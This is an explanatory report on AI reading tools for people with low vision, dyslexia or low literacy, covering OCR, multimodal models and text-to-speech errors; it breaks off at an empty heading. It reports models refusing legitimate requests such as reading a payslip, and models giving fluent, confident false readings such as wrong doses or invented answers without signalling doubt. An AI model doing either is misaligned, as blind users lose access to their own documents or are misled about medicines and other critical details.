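# AI Reading Tools for People with Low Vision, Dyslexia or Low Literacy: Benefits, Errors and Safety

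## Three kinds of reading difficulty and the tools that address them

AI reading tools are programs that help people who have trouble reading a text by speaking it aloud, enlarging it, rewording it in plainer language or cutting it to its main points. The Kurzweil Reading Machine, introduced in 1976, scanned a printed page and read it aloud in a synthetic voice. Phones can now do this too, and since about 2023 phone apps have also been able to send the page to an AI system that explains it, shortens it or answers questions about it.

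The three groups of readers with the most to gain from these tools have difficulty at different stages of reading. People with sight loss cannot see the print, or see it blurred or only in part, though they may understand every word when someone reads it aloud. People with dyslexia see the print well but are slow or inaccurate at decoding, which means turning written letters into words. People with low literacy often decode poorly too, and may not know what some of the words mean even after decoding them.

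### How large the groups are

Low vision is sight loss that glasses cannot correct but that leaves some usable sight. *An analysis of the global, regional, and national burden of blindness* gives figures of about 43.3 million blind people and 295 million with moderate to severe impairment. The best-known global figure, at least 2.2 billion people with a near or distance impairment, comes from the WHO's *Blindness and vision impairment* (2023). It is much too broad for low vision because it includes hundreds of millions who only need reading glasses. Moderate impairment starts when distance vision falls below 6/18, according to *Global trends and disparities in burden of blindness and vision loss*. A person with 6/18 vision must stand six metres away to make out what someone with standard sight can see from eighteen. Blindness starts below 3/60.

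Even the 295 million include people who could see well with glasses. *Global uncorrected refractive error and presbyopia* reports estimates of 124 to 157 million people whose moderate or severe impairment comes from an uncorrected refractive error. Subtracting them leaves roughly 140 to 170 million people with low vision. This figure is approximate because the estimates rest on different models, and it still includes some people with cataracts that a surgeon could remove.

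Dyslexia is a lasting difficulty in recognising and spelling words, and low intelligence does not cause it. The International Dyslexia Association's *2025 Dyslexia Definition Project* (2025) specifies that the difficulty persists even with teaching that works for the person's classmates. It may affect accuracy, speed or both, and slowness is the more common problem in languages with regular spelling. The association's previous definition, from 2002, compared reading with a person's other cognitive abilities, which encouraged assessors to look for a gap between reading and IQ. The new definition drops this comparison because these difficulties occur across the whole range of cognitive profiles.

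The definition sets no cut-off, so the size of the group depends on where researchers draw a line through a continuous range of ability. According to *Insights into Dyslexia Genetics Research from the Last Two Decades*, a cut-off 1.5 standard deviations below the average includes about 7% of people, while a cut-off one standard deviation below includes about 16%. The meta-analysis *Prevalence of Developmental Dyslexia in Primary School Children* pooled studies from around the world and found a prevalence of 7.1%, with no significant difference between alphabetic scripts and scripts such as Chinese. It covered only children, but a similar share of adults is plausible because the difficulty lasts.

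Low literacy means reading skill too weak for everyday documents, whatever the cause. The best measurements come from the Survey of Adult Skills, which the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs about once every ten years. The latest round, in 2022–23, tested people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. On average, 26% scored at or below Level 1 in literacy, with shares ranging from 10% in Japan to 53% in Chile, according to the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*.

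About 17% of adults were at Level 1. They can find a piece of information on a single page of up to a few hundred words if the question points to it fairly directly. Another 9% were below Level 1 and can handle single sentences or very short, simple paragraphs. Readers need Level 2 skills to keep more than one condition in mind, so both groups would probably find it too hard to follow a letter that grants a payment if one thing is true, unless another is also true. Worldwide counts use a much lower threshold for literacy. UN DESA's *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world* reports that 739 million young people and adults lacked basic literacy in 2024, two-thirds of them women.

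Adults with weak reading skills struggle in different ways. The OECD's *Do countries face different low-skill challenges?* (2026) used a test in which adults judged whether a sentence made sense, and recorded both their answers and their speed. Someone in the middle of Level 1 got about nine in ten right. Adults at that level needed around six seconds a sentence, against four for the best readers, and the OECD concludes that most low-skilled adults can decode but do so with effort. It then sorted the adults with low skills (in literacy or numeracy) by speed and accuracy. About a quarter were fast and accurate, a quarter accurate but slow, a quarter fast but inaccurate and a quarter both slow and inaccurate. The groups are similar in size partly because the analysts set the speed threshold at the median for low-skilled adults. The differences between readers are still real, and language background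 accounts for some of them, as 31% of the slow and inaccurate readers were not native speakers of the test language. The review by Bar-Kochva, Vágvölgyi and Bulajić, *The Abilities and Deficits in Reading and Writing of Low Literate Adults*, likewise found weaknesses in decoding, word recognition and spelling as well as in comprehension.

These totals can't meaningfully be added together. An adult with undiagnosed dyslexia may well be counted in the OECD's 26%, and the OECD survey only covers people up to 65, although most people with sight loss are over 50.

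### The simple view of reading

A short equation helps to show which tool should help which reader. Gough and Tunmer (1986), in *Decoding, Reading, and Reading Disability*, proposed that

R = D × C

where R is reading comprehension, D is decoding and C is language comprehension, meaning the ability to understand the same language when it is spoken. Each runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Because the two factors multiply, a zero in either gives a zero overall. An average five-year-old understands plenty of speech and cannot read, while an adult who has learned the rules of Italian pronunciation can read an Italian newspaper aloud without understanding a word.

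Gough and Tunmer held that every dyslexic reader is a poor decoder, and cited tests with invented words, which nobody can recognise from memory. In one test, dyslexic sixth-graders pronounced about 14 of 35 such words correctly, fewer than ordinary second-graders did. The equation also implies that people who decode perfectly read exactly as well as they listen. Gough and Tunmer found some support for this in a study of twelve children who decoded exceptionally well but understood little. The children, whose average age was 8.2 years, read with the comprehension of a child of 6.3 and listened with that of a child of 6.0.

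If that is right, software that reads text aloud should raise a poor decoder's reading comprehension to the level of their listening comprehension, but no higher. Consider two invented readers, one with dyslexia (D = 0.4, C = 0.9) and one with low literacy (D = 0.5, C = 0.6). Suppose speech raises D to about 1, and plainer wording closes half the gap between C and 1.

| Reader | Print as it stands | Speech | Plainer wording | Both |
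|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyslexia | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 1 × 0.9 = 0.90 | 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 | 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 |
| Low literacy | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 1 × 0.6 = 0.60 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.80 |

The two readers start at similar levels, but hearing the text helps the dyslexic reader more. That reader gains 0.54, which leaves little room for further improvement. The other reader gains 0.30 and still misses a good deal, because hearing an unknown word does not explain what it means. Plainer wording does almost nothing for the dyslexic reader, but for the other reader it adds 0.10 in print and 0.20 when a voice reads the text.

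Plainer wording affects C because knowing what words mean is part of understanding both spoken and written language, as *Vocabulary does not complicate the simple view of reading* argues. A reader's C also depends on the text. The same person may score 0.6 on a tax notice and 0.9 on a note from a neighbour, and rewording the notice in plainer language raises the first score some way towards the second. Plainer wording may also help D a little, since *Adults with low proficiency in literacy or numeracy*, an earlier OECD paper, found that these adults easily recognise common words in print.

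The equation has no term for eyesight. For a blind person facing a printed page, R is zero no matter how large C is. Speech raises R to the level of C, the largest gain of all. Many people with low vision can also use magnification, which lets them keep reading with their eyes.

The numbers in the table are illustrative, and no test could produce them. Hoover (2023) defends the model in *The simple view of reading and its broad types of reading difficulties* but accepts that nobody can say what perfect comprehension of a language would be, so researchers score people against others of their age or school grade. In the studies Hoover reviews, the two factors together explain roughly 50 to 90% of the differences in reading comprehension.

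Support for multiplying the factors rather than adding them is mixed. *Response to intervention for high school students* describes work in which the multiplicative link weakened among older pupils and an additive model looked worth considering. If the factors add, plainer wording helps the second reader in the table equally with or without speech. Hoover replies that the two models are hard to tell apart in a sample without very weak readers. That is fair, and it means the question is least settled for the readers who most need these tools.

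Setting D to 1 overstates the benefit of speech, because a listener has to keep up with the voice and cannot glance back up the page, and synthetic voices mispronounce names and abbreviations. A C of 0.9 may also be too high for some dyslexic readers, because people who read less meet fewer new words. The International Dyslexia Association lists slower growth in language and knowledge among the secondary consequences of dyslexia. Trials are needed to measure how much of the predicted gain real readers get.

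### From the page to the reader

A printed letter can pass through four steps before it reaches one of these readers. First, a camera takes a picture of it. Optical character recognition (OCR) software then turns the picture into text. A language model, an AI system trained to predict text, may rewrite the result. Finally, the device enlarges the words on its screen or reads them aloud with text-to-speech software. An email or web page is already text, so it skips the first two steps. Each step works only on the output of the one before it, so if the OCR software misreads a 3 as an 8, the voice will read out the 8 with no sign of an error.

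A screen reader does more than text-to-speech. It speaks everything on a screen, including buttons and menus, or shows it in braille, and lets the user move through a document by heading, line or single letter. VoiceOver on Apple devices and NVDA on Windows are widely used.

The rewriting step takes two main forms, simplification and summary. Simplification puts a text into easier language while trying to keep all its content, and a summary shortens the text by leaving content out on purpose. Omitting one of two deadlines in a letter is therefore an error in a simplification, but may be what the reader asked for in a summary. In *SimplifyMyText*, Färber, Aghdam and colleagues (2025) also distinguish plain language, meant for the general public, from easy language, which is simplified further for people with cognitive or reading disabilities.

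Several tools available in 2026 cover more than one step. Seeing AI, a free Microsoft app, reads print aloud through the phone's camera. Be My Eyes began by connecting blind people to sighted volunteers over video and has since added AI descriptions of photographs. Operating systems and browsers have reading modes, such as Apple's Accessibility Reader and Microsoft's Immersive Reader, which remove clutter, change the spacing and type, and read the text aloud. General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on multimodal models, which are language models that also take images as input, so they can recognise, rewrite and explain text in response to one request. Reading text is the most common use of AI image description among blind and low-vision people. In the American Foundation for the Blind survey that Hanuschock and Silverman (2026) analysed in *Innovation for Access*, 93% of blind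 and low-vision users of AI image description reported using it for this purpose.

### Repeatable errors and generated errors

Older and newer tools make different kinds of mistakes. A screen reader applies fixed rules to existing text, and most of its mistakes recur. It may say "drive" for "Dr", or read a French paragraph with English sounds because the page has no language label. *Dyslexia & Digital Accessibility* (Deacon, 2026) lists what speech software needs from a web page, including a correct language declaration, a logical reading order and real text instead of pictures of text. If one of these is missing, the same fault tends to recur on every visit. Regular users learn the faults, and when something sounds odd they can have the word spelled out because the original text is still there.

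A language model writes new text one word or part of a word at a time, choosing among the continuations that its training has made probable. Most services add some randomness to the choice, so two requests about the same photograph can produce different answers. The sentences are fluent whether or not they match the page. One participant in the survey that Hanuschock and Silverman analysed photographed a tube of skin medication, asked for the directions and was told to "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". The participant caught the mistake only because the medication was an ointment; the instruction was worded like a real medicine label and would have seemed plausible for a box of tablets.

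Simplification can produce the same kind of error. Färber and colleagues illustrate their system with a research abstract about image recognition. The abstract reports that a program's first guess was wrong for 37.5% of pictures. The simplified version for the general public keeps the figure but loses its meaning, stating that the program makes a mistake "only 37.5% of the top time".

Repeatable errors can also do harm. A screen reader that reads a table's columns in the wrong order may match a dose to the wrong drug every time. Tools that generate a new version of a text can show the original beside it, but this helps some readers much more than others. A blind person with a screen reader can check a doubtful sentence against the original letter by letter. Someone who asked for a simpler version because the original was too hard would have to check it against that same hard text.

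## Turning a photograph of print into text

A photograph of a printed page is a grid of coloured dots. Software has to work out which dots belong to print, which characters they form and in what order a person would read them. Classical OCR does this in separate stages, while a multimodal model turns the picture into text in a single process. Both misread pages. A listener can often hear that classical OCR has failed, but a multimodal model's mistakes are harder to notice because they tend to sound like ordinary text.

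### Classical OCR

A classical program usually begins by straightening the picture and raising the contrast between ink and paper. It then looks for regions of text, separating print from logos, table borders and the background, and divides each region into lines. Any text it misses at this stage will not appear in the result.

The next stage is recognition. Older programs cut each line into single characters and compared every shape with stored examples. Newer ones pass a whole line through a neural network, which gives each possible character a probability at each position along the line. In both designs, the output depends mostly on the shapes on the page. Finally, the program puts the lines in order. It must detect that a newsletter has two columns, for instance, because reading straight across them would join half of one sentence to half of another.

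When print is unclear, the recogniser picks the characters that look most similar, whether or not they make a word. "Take with warm milk" may come out as "Tahe wlth warrn rnilk". The synthetic voice then speaks nonsense, so the listener knows to take another picture.

Misread numbers lack this warning sign, since "16 mg" sounds as normal as "10 mg". Many OCR programs check their output against a dictionary, which removes some of the garbled text but occasionally replaces an unusual surname with a common word.

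### How a multimodal model reads a page

A multimodal model divides the photograph into small patches, converts each patch into a list of numbers and passes these to a language model together with the user's request. The model writes its answer in tokens (words or parts of words), and the probability of each token depends on the image, the request and the tokens before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole reading:

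P(text | image, request) = P(t₁ | image, request) × P(t₂ | image, request, t₁) × P(t₃ | image, request, t₁, t₂) × …

where t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens. These probabilities depend partly on the marks in the picture and partly on what usually stood in such a place in the model's training texts. With sharp print the picture dominates. As the print gets fainter, the usual wording counts for more.

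Suppose, for example, that a smudged label fits "15 mg" twice as well as "10 mg", but "10 mg" followed the drug's name five times as often in the training texts. Combining the two gives odds of five to two in favour of 10 mg, a probability of about 71%. A multimodal model does not calculate this explicitly, but its output reflects a similar balance. If the label really says 15 mg, the user hears a dose that is common and plausible but wrong. One survey respondent received an equally fluent instruction to chew tablets when the product was a skin ointment.

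*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of models replacing printed text with a more expected word. The researchers showed four models a picture of a jagged speech bubble containing the letters "cirto" and asked for the text in the bubble. All four answered "Grito", Spanish for "shout", on each of three tries. The letters were legible, but "Grito" was the word a reader would expect in a bubble of that shape. Su and colleagues point out that one example cannot show how often this happens.

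Other researchers have studied the problem by deliberately altering text. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) tests models on documents with changed characters, keeping the text fully legible so that a model could copy it exactly. (VLM stands for vision-language model, another name for a multimodal model.) The paper argues that the expectations that help these models read well may also lead them to rewrite imperfect text without any sign of the change. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) compared five such models with two traditional OCR systems on printed editions of Ancient Greek and Arabic texts. When characters were altered, every multimodal model strayed further from the displayed text than either traditional system. On unaltered scans, the multimodal models also made errors that the older systems never made, such as repeating a passage over and over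 or switching to the wrong script. These editions are very different from everyday documents such as gas bills, but the comparison distinguishes copying from guessing, which ordinary accuracy tests don't.

Multimodal models also often misread strings that look like words but mean nothing, according to *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (2025). This is a concern for everyday reading because surnames, reference numbers and the brand names of medicines carry little meaning to help a model read them.

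Relying on context still helps on most pages. It lets a model restore a faint letter that classical OCR would get wrong, and *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) attributes the best results on many OCR benchmarks to it. CER is the character error rate, the share of characters the software gets wrong. The paper, which deals with historical Uruguayan documents, warns that many benchmarks consist mainly of modern documents, mostly in clean scans, so a rising score may partly reflect better guessing. CER also treats all characters alike, so a leaflet of 1,000 characters with one wrong digit in the dose has an error rate of 0.1%.

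### Blur, glare, cropping and curved bottles

Guessing matters most when the photograph is poor, and people who cannot see the phone's screen take more poor photographs. Blur spreads each stroke and closes the small gaps that distinguish a 3 from an 8 or a c from an e. Glare from a lamp on glossy paper turns part of the print white. No software can recover that part from the picture, but a second photograph from another angle may show it.

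Cropping is harder to notice because the resulting text can still sound complete. If the edge of the picture cuts off the line "unless your doctor tells you otherwise", the rest of the instruction is still a full sentence. Classical OCR will output only that sentence, and a multimodal model may add a likely ending.

Bottles combine several of these problems. Letters towards the sides look narrower, straight lines of print appear bent, and part of the label is round the back. Before multimodal models reached reading apps, Granquist and colleagues tested Seeing AI and OrCam, a small camera that clips to a pair of glasses and reads text aloud. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two tools identified 100% of the words on flat print such as magazines but only 13% on curved surfaces such as pill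 bottles. With so few words read out, a listener can at least tell that the reading has failed.

Lighting and aim matter for wearable cameras too. *Prospective pilot safety, feasibility study of an optic-to-audio device for children* reports that the OrCam MyEye2 needed bright surroundings and a steady, accurately positioned head when tested with children who had CLN3 disease, a rare inherited condition that causes blindness. Seeing AI's Short Text mode, described in *Scene Text Access*, avoids the need to aim a single photograph. It takes pictures continuously and speaks whatever text it finds, so the user can move the phone or turn a bottle until the words make sense.

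Users of newer AI tools still run into these difficulties. Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, surveyed 106 people with visual impairments through an online recruitment service. Of these, 87% used AI as a visual assistant or would, and 9% declined, citing accuracy and reliability among their reasons. Many respondents reported inaccurate answers that they could not easily verify. They also listed problems with small or messy handwriting, poor lighting and low-resolution pictures.

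### Two weeks of photographs from blind and low-vision users

In a diary study at Cornell University, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues recorded how a multimodal model handled the pictures people took in daily life. Twenty blind and low-vision people aged 19 to 75, thirteen of them blind, used an iPhone app called VisionPal for two weeks between October and December 2024. The researchers built the app to work like Seeing AI and ran it on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released that year. Users took a photograph, received a one-sentence description and could then ask questions about the picture. They rated their satisfaction and trust in a short survey afterwards. The participants made 551 entries and asked at least one question in 375 of them. Some were reading recipes or tax documents, and others wanted to identify a medicine or confirm a dose.

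The researchers then checked the app's descriptions against the photographs, scoring each one 3 if it contained nothing false, 2 if it contained one false detail and 1 if it contained more. The average was 2.9, and 92% of descriptions scored 3. These scores are weak evidence of how well the app reads print, because a description such as "a white box of tablets on a table" would score 3 without including a word of the label.

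The answers to questions were much less accurate. Of the 549 questions that could be answered from the photograph, the app gave false information for 122 (22.2%) and refused to answer another 59 (almost 11%). It did worst on questions that asked it to extract text or graphics. The right-hand column of the table comes from subtracting those questions from the study's totals.

| Result | Text and graphics (156 questions) | All other questions (393) |
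|---|---|---|
| Correct, or correct but incomplete | 64 (41%) | 282 (72%) |
| Some or all of the answer false | 54 (35%) | 68 (17%) |
| Refusal | 28 (18%) | 31 (8%) |
| No relevant reply, or a technical failure | 10 (6%) | 12 (3%) |

The error rate for text was therefore twice the rate for everything else. It rises to 46% if unanswered questions are excluded, since 54 of the app's 118 answers about text contained something false. Poor photography can't explain much of this, because the researchers had already removed questions whose pictures were too blurred or badly framed to show the answer.

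Many of the errors were small. The app gave a wrong address, a wrong cooking time, or a medicine dose of 100 mg instead of 200 mg. One participant was given the wrong plane seat number and discovered the mistake while boarding. Even so, participants rated the information an average of 3.76 out of 5 for trust and 4.13 for satisfaction, and fewer than 7% of ratings were in the bottom two grades. Each rating covered a whole entry, including the usually accurate description, so the average trust score does not measure how much people trusted the answers about text.

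The app refused in the wrong cases. Most refusals to read text came when the model classed the content as sensitive, but the app still gave confident-sounding answers when the print was unreadable. About one entry in six contained private material, such as medical or financial details or someone's face, and the app handled it inconsistently. One participant received a full reading of a letter about salary payments, while another asked for similar details from an envelope and was refused. A third got past a refusal by accident, with a misspelled request to describe a man. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues conclude that the outcome depended on the wording of the request and the composition of the picture as well as on the content. If the app refuses to read a payslip, a blind person may have to show it to a neighbour, which is a greater loss of privacy than having the model read it.

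The study has several limits. All the participants were experienced users of such apps, and beginners might frame pictures and word questions less well. Participants knew that researchers would see their entries, and the instructions told them not to rely on the app alone for critical decisions, so they may have avoided using it for some risky tasks. The number of entries per person ranged from 5 to 62. The request for a one-sentence description also meant that most reading happened in response to follow-up questions, whereas another app might read out a whole label at once. The study gives good evidence that the app was much worse at reading than at describing, but its error rates date from late 2024, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

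### Small models and questions with no answer

Instead of using an app that sends every picture to a company's servers, anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computer, which would keep the payslip at home. In addition to their survey, Karamolegkou and colleagues, from the University of Copenhagen and Heriot-Watt University, tested twelve open models. The models had between 3 and 11 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards.

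The five tasks were describing photographs, answering questions about photographs, reading braille in images, recognising objects in videos and answering questions about videos. Except for the braille, the material came from blind and low-vision people. The photographs come from VizWiz, a collection of pictures and questions that visually impaired people submitted, and include the blur and poor framing of real use.

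On the English VizWiz questions, nine models scored between 40% and 76%. The two best, PaliGemma and MiniCPM-V-2.6, had seen VizWiz material in training, an advantage they would not have with a new user's photographs. The best of the others scored 65%. When the researchers translated 500 of the questions and their answers into 34 other languages, no model averaged more than 45%, and PaliGemma's score fell from 76% to 17%. One model correctly read the title of a book, *Dog Years*, when asked in English, but when asked in Greek it replied in Greek that it could not answer. Automatic translation may explain some of the drop, since human checkers found errors in about 16% of the translated items they reviewed.

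Only one of eight models, Qwen2-VL, could read braille from an image to a useful degree. It scored 74 on a 100-point measure of how closely its transcription matched the original, while the others scored 10 or less. The gap seems to come from a lack of training examples, because training another model, Llama 3.2, on braille images raised its score from 9 to about 86.

The models did worst on questions that could not be answered from the video. The researchers wrote 882 questions about 98 videos, and a third of the questions were about things the video did not show. The correct reply to these was that the video did not contain enough information, but seven models gave that reply between 8% and 18% of the time. One model replied "Amazon" when asked what was written on a parcel, although the video did not show the answer.

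The researchers then told the models to reply "Not enough information" where appropriate. Most still got half or fewer of the unanswerable questions right. Two improved sharply but began to give the same reply to questions they could have answered. Someone reading a pill bottle could get an invented dose from the first kind of model, and no dose from the second even when it is plainly visible. Specialised training may work better than instructions. In *Seeing is Believing?* (2025), a small model trained to decline when unsure beat GPT-4o by about 28 percentage points on a test with degraded documents.

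### How well 2026 models read text in images

Newer models make far fewer mistakes on simple tasks, but the same model can get a question right on one try and wrong on the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, 316 of them with images. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model attempted every question six times.

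The usual score is the share of single tries that succeed. Kelly and colleagues added a stricter one, the chance that a model gets four tries right on all four variants, sixteen in a row. If a model answered a question correctly c times out of six, the chance that four tries picked from those six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A model that slips once in six tries has a single-try score of 83% on that question. Its chance of four correct tries is only 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the results for the four variants gives the score for the family.

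The table shows the highest- and lowest-ranked model from each of the three companies in the test.

| Model | Single tries correct, all questions | Sixteen in a row, all questions | Sixteen in a row, vision questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 74.8% | 25.6% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 96.8% | 85.8% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 68.7% | 18.6% | 4.1% |
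| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | 83.6% | 41.6% | 26.1% |

The lower-ranked models in the table are small and fast, and they cost less to run. How reliably an app reads may therefore depend heavily on which model its maker chose, and the user may not know which.

The vision questions cover colours, counting, arrows and charts as well as text, so the last column does not measure reading alone. Visual perception errors made up 73% of all wrong answers, but the most common were misjudged positions and miscounted objects. Of the 544 questions, 44 tested reading, mainly of handwriting or distorted print. These were among the easiest kinds of question for people and among those the models answered least accurately.

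Giving a model more time to reason, a setting many services offer, does little for vision. On the sixteen-in-a-row measure, the high setting raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision tasks. Models also seldom signalled doubt when they were wrong. OpenAI's models expressed uncertainty or offered an alternative on 7% of the questions they failed, Google's on 14% and Anthropic's on 39%. These percentages are approximate because another AI model labelled the replies.

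Progress has still been quick. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 30.5% on the vision measure, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 62.4%. Both models came out after the researchers finished writing the questions, so the gain didn't come from choosing questions that only the older model failed.

Su and colleagues tested reading more directly, and their results look much worse. Their benchmark has 2,876 questions about images, each of which three people had independently answered correctly. On the questions about text, the best of eight models, Qwen-3.8-Max, solved 62.7%, and GPT-6 Astra solved 58.0%. On the narrower task of recognising what text says, GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 45.3%. The scoring was generous, since a model needed only one correct answer in three tries.

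GPT-6 Astra also took the test by Kelly and colleagues and got 96.8% of single tries right. The two results are hard to compare because the 96.8% covers every kind of question, including many with no image. Both groups of researchers also looked for questions that people find easy and models find hard, and left out those that models already answered reliably. Neither percentage estimates how often a model would misread an ordinary letter, which should be easier than questions picked for their difficulty.

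The images also differ from photographs taken by blind people. Most images in *Humanity's First Exam* came from Google's own image generator, while Su and colleagues collected theirs from the web and discarded low-quality ones. Photographs with a thumb over the lens or a label half in shadow would be rare in either set, so neither can show how far the 35% error rate on text has fallen since GPT-4o.

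## Reading text aloud

Traditional text-to-speech software expands numbers, units and abbreviations into words, decides how to pronounce each word, and then generates the audio. Many newer systems use a single neural model for most or all of these steps. They sound more human but can skip, repeat or replace words. Hearing a text read aloud helps many children with reading disabilities understand it, though the average gain is modest and the evidence for adults is limited.

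### How software speaks a dosage line

The first step, text normalisation, replaces symbols with the words a person would say, which depend on the context. *A Chat About Boring Problems* (2023) gives the example of "1/4", which might be "a quarter" in a recipe and "the first of April" on a British form. The second step looks up each word in a pronouncing dictionary and applies spelling rules to words the dictionary lacks. It also chooses between the two pronunciations of a word like "read". In the third step, older programs join recorded fragments of speech or calculate the sound from rules, while newer ones use a neural network trained on recordings of people talking.

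For example, a listener should hear the line "Take 0.5 mg b.d." as "Take zero point five milligrams twice a day", since b.d. stands for the Latin *bis die*, twice a day. The table gives invented examples of how each step could go wrong.

| Step | What goes wrong | What the listener hears |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding symbols | The program takes the decimal point for the end of a sentence | "Take zero. Five milligrams twice a day" |
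| Expanding symbols | The program picks the wrong unit | "Take zero point five micrograms twice a day" |
| Expanding symbols | The program has no entry for b.d. | "Take zero point five milligrams bee dee" |
| Choosing pronunciations | The program treats b.d. as a word | "Take zero point five milligrams bud" |
| Generating the sound | A neural voice skips two words | "Take five milligrams twice a day" |

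"Bee dee" and "bud" are unhelpful, but the listener can at least notice that something is missing. The last error multiplies the dose by ten, and the listener may not notice it because it sounds normal.

### Numbers, units and abbreviations

In *Last Words* (2026), Li and Sproat call a fluent reading with the wrong meaning an "unrecoverable error". Hand-written rules mostly avoid these errors, because a rule that turns "mg" into "milligrams" does so every time. Early neural networks made them often. The network in *RNN Approaches to Text Normalization* (2016) had learned what kinds of expression follow a number, and it sometimes replaced one unit with another. Rare units are a particular problem. In *Text normalization using memory augmented neural networks* (2018), the training data contained "kg" more than 200 times but "mA" (milliamperes) fewer than ten times, and the network still read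 out some completely wrong digits and units.

Researchers disagree about how far language models have solved this. *A Chat About Boring Problems* reports that errors almost disappear when a large language model expands the text. Li and Sproat reply that it took GPT-4 to match a good hand-written system, and that some unrecoverable errors remained. They have since become more optimistic. They invented six number systems that no model could have seen in training. They then gave two of Anthropic's Claude models a few dozen examples of each and asked them to name 500 new numbers below a million. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, did poorly. Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, made no mistakes in four of the systems, and its apparent mistakes in the other two came from a bug in the researchers' rules.

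The models that read text aloud are usually much smaller than Opus 4.8, a very large model that writes text. In *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS*, Xiang, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested their own voice model and five others on 1,375 difficult expressions in Chinese and English. Another AI model compared a transcript of each recording with a list of acceptable readings. Their model had the best overall score in English but still misread about a third of the expressions.

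| Type of expression (English) | Read correctly by Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS |
|---|---|
| Money | 82.8% |
| Numbers, dates and times | 78.2% |
| Serial numbers, codes and addresses | 61.5% |
| Abbreviations and acronyms | 59.4% |
| Formulas, units and symbols | 45.1% |
| All types | 65.7% |

The last category includes chemical equations, so "0.5 mg" should be easier to read aloud than you would expect from the category's 45%. But official letters and medicine labels contain many items of the other kinds.

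The usual accuracy measure, word error rate, hides this weakness. It compares the text with a speech-recognition transcript of the recording and counts the wrong, missing and extra words. On a standard test with short English clips, the same model had a word error rate of 1.54%, lower than the 2.14% for recordings of real people. (The people score above zero partly because the speech recogniser makes mistakes too.) Word error rate, like the character error rate for OCR, gives every mistake the same weight. Medical terms make up only 2.7% of the words in a set of medical conversations described in *MedWER* (2026), so software that transcribed all of them wrongly and everything else correctly would have an error rate of 2.7%.

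One remedy is to have a language model write out the symbols before the voice model speaks. *EmergentTTS-Eval* (2025) tried this with GPT-4.1-mini and found new errors. The language model often split abbreviations that people say as words into separate letters, and it rewrote a price of $12.40½ as "$12.40 5/10".

### Skipped, repeated and invented words

A mispronunciation usually affects one word, sounds odd and recurs whenever the word does. Newer voices can also skip or repeat words. Many of them are language models that generate sound much as a chatbot generates text. Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS, for example, predicts 12.5 tokens per second of speech, basing each one on the text and the tokens before it. The model skips words if it jumps ahead in the text and repeats them if it fails to move on. It can also produce speech that makes sense but isn't in the text. *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based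 TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets* (2025) associates this error with long sentences. In some of the errors in that paper, the model's uncertainty fell as the error occurred, so software could not rely on uncertainty to catch them.

*Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak et al., 2026) estimated how often this happens when voice models imitate a speaker from a short recording. It flagged clips that ran much longer than the original recording or took more than a second per word. These made up 2.5% of clips from Qwen3-TTS in one mode, 4.1% in another, and 18.5% of clips from XTTS-v2, an open voice model. Nearly all the flagged XTTS-v2 clips were short lines of emotional dialogue or air-traffic radio.

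Two of the researchers then checked 100 flagged and 100 unflagged clips. Judging by their figures, 54 of the flagged clips and three of the unflagged ones contained a real error. The team concludes that the flagged rates overstate the true error rates. This is probably right for XTTS-v2, whose true rate would be about 12%. But the rule flagged fewer than 5% of the Qwen3-TTS clips. If 3% of the rest contain errors, as in the checked sample, the true rate is about 4% to 5%, slightly above the flagged rate. Three clips are too few to show whether the flagged rate for Qwen3-TTS is too high or too low.

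Long texts are harder to read aloud accurately. In *Taming Long-form Text-to-Speech*, Wang, Durmuş and colleagues (2026) had a small version of Qwen3-TTS read scripts from customer-service calls ten times each. The average word error rate was 2.7% for scripts under 500 words and 16.6% for those of 1,500 words or more. In the worst of the ten runs, the long scripts averaged 35.2%. The increase came from skips of at least ten words in a row and from wrong or invented passages of at least twenty words.

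Wang and colleagues, most of whom work for the speech company Argmax, also built a repair method. It tracks the model's place in the text and, when that place jumps or stalls, goes back and generates the passage again. This cut the worst-run figure for long scripts from 35.2% to 3.4%, but it did little for the longest scripts with another model, VoxCPM2. A reading app could avoid much of the problem by sending the voice model a few paragraphs at a time.

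Because the speech varies between runs, listening twice may expose a mistake, provided the app generates new speech each time instead of replaying a stored copy. For the same reason, a tester who hears a letter read correctly once can't be sure the next listener will too.

Repeated phrases can cause reading errors even when the text is short. *Repetition, Not Length* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) tested six voice models on sentences in which a phrase occurred many times, each matched with a sentence of the same length that had no immediate repeats. When the phrase occurred six or more times, the models read 18.2% of the repetitive sentences exactly right, compared with 94.3% of the matched sentences. A weekly medicine chart with "one tablet" in every box comes close to this level of repetition, though few letters do.

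### Tables, headings and reading order

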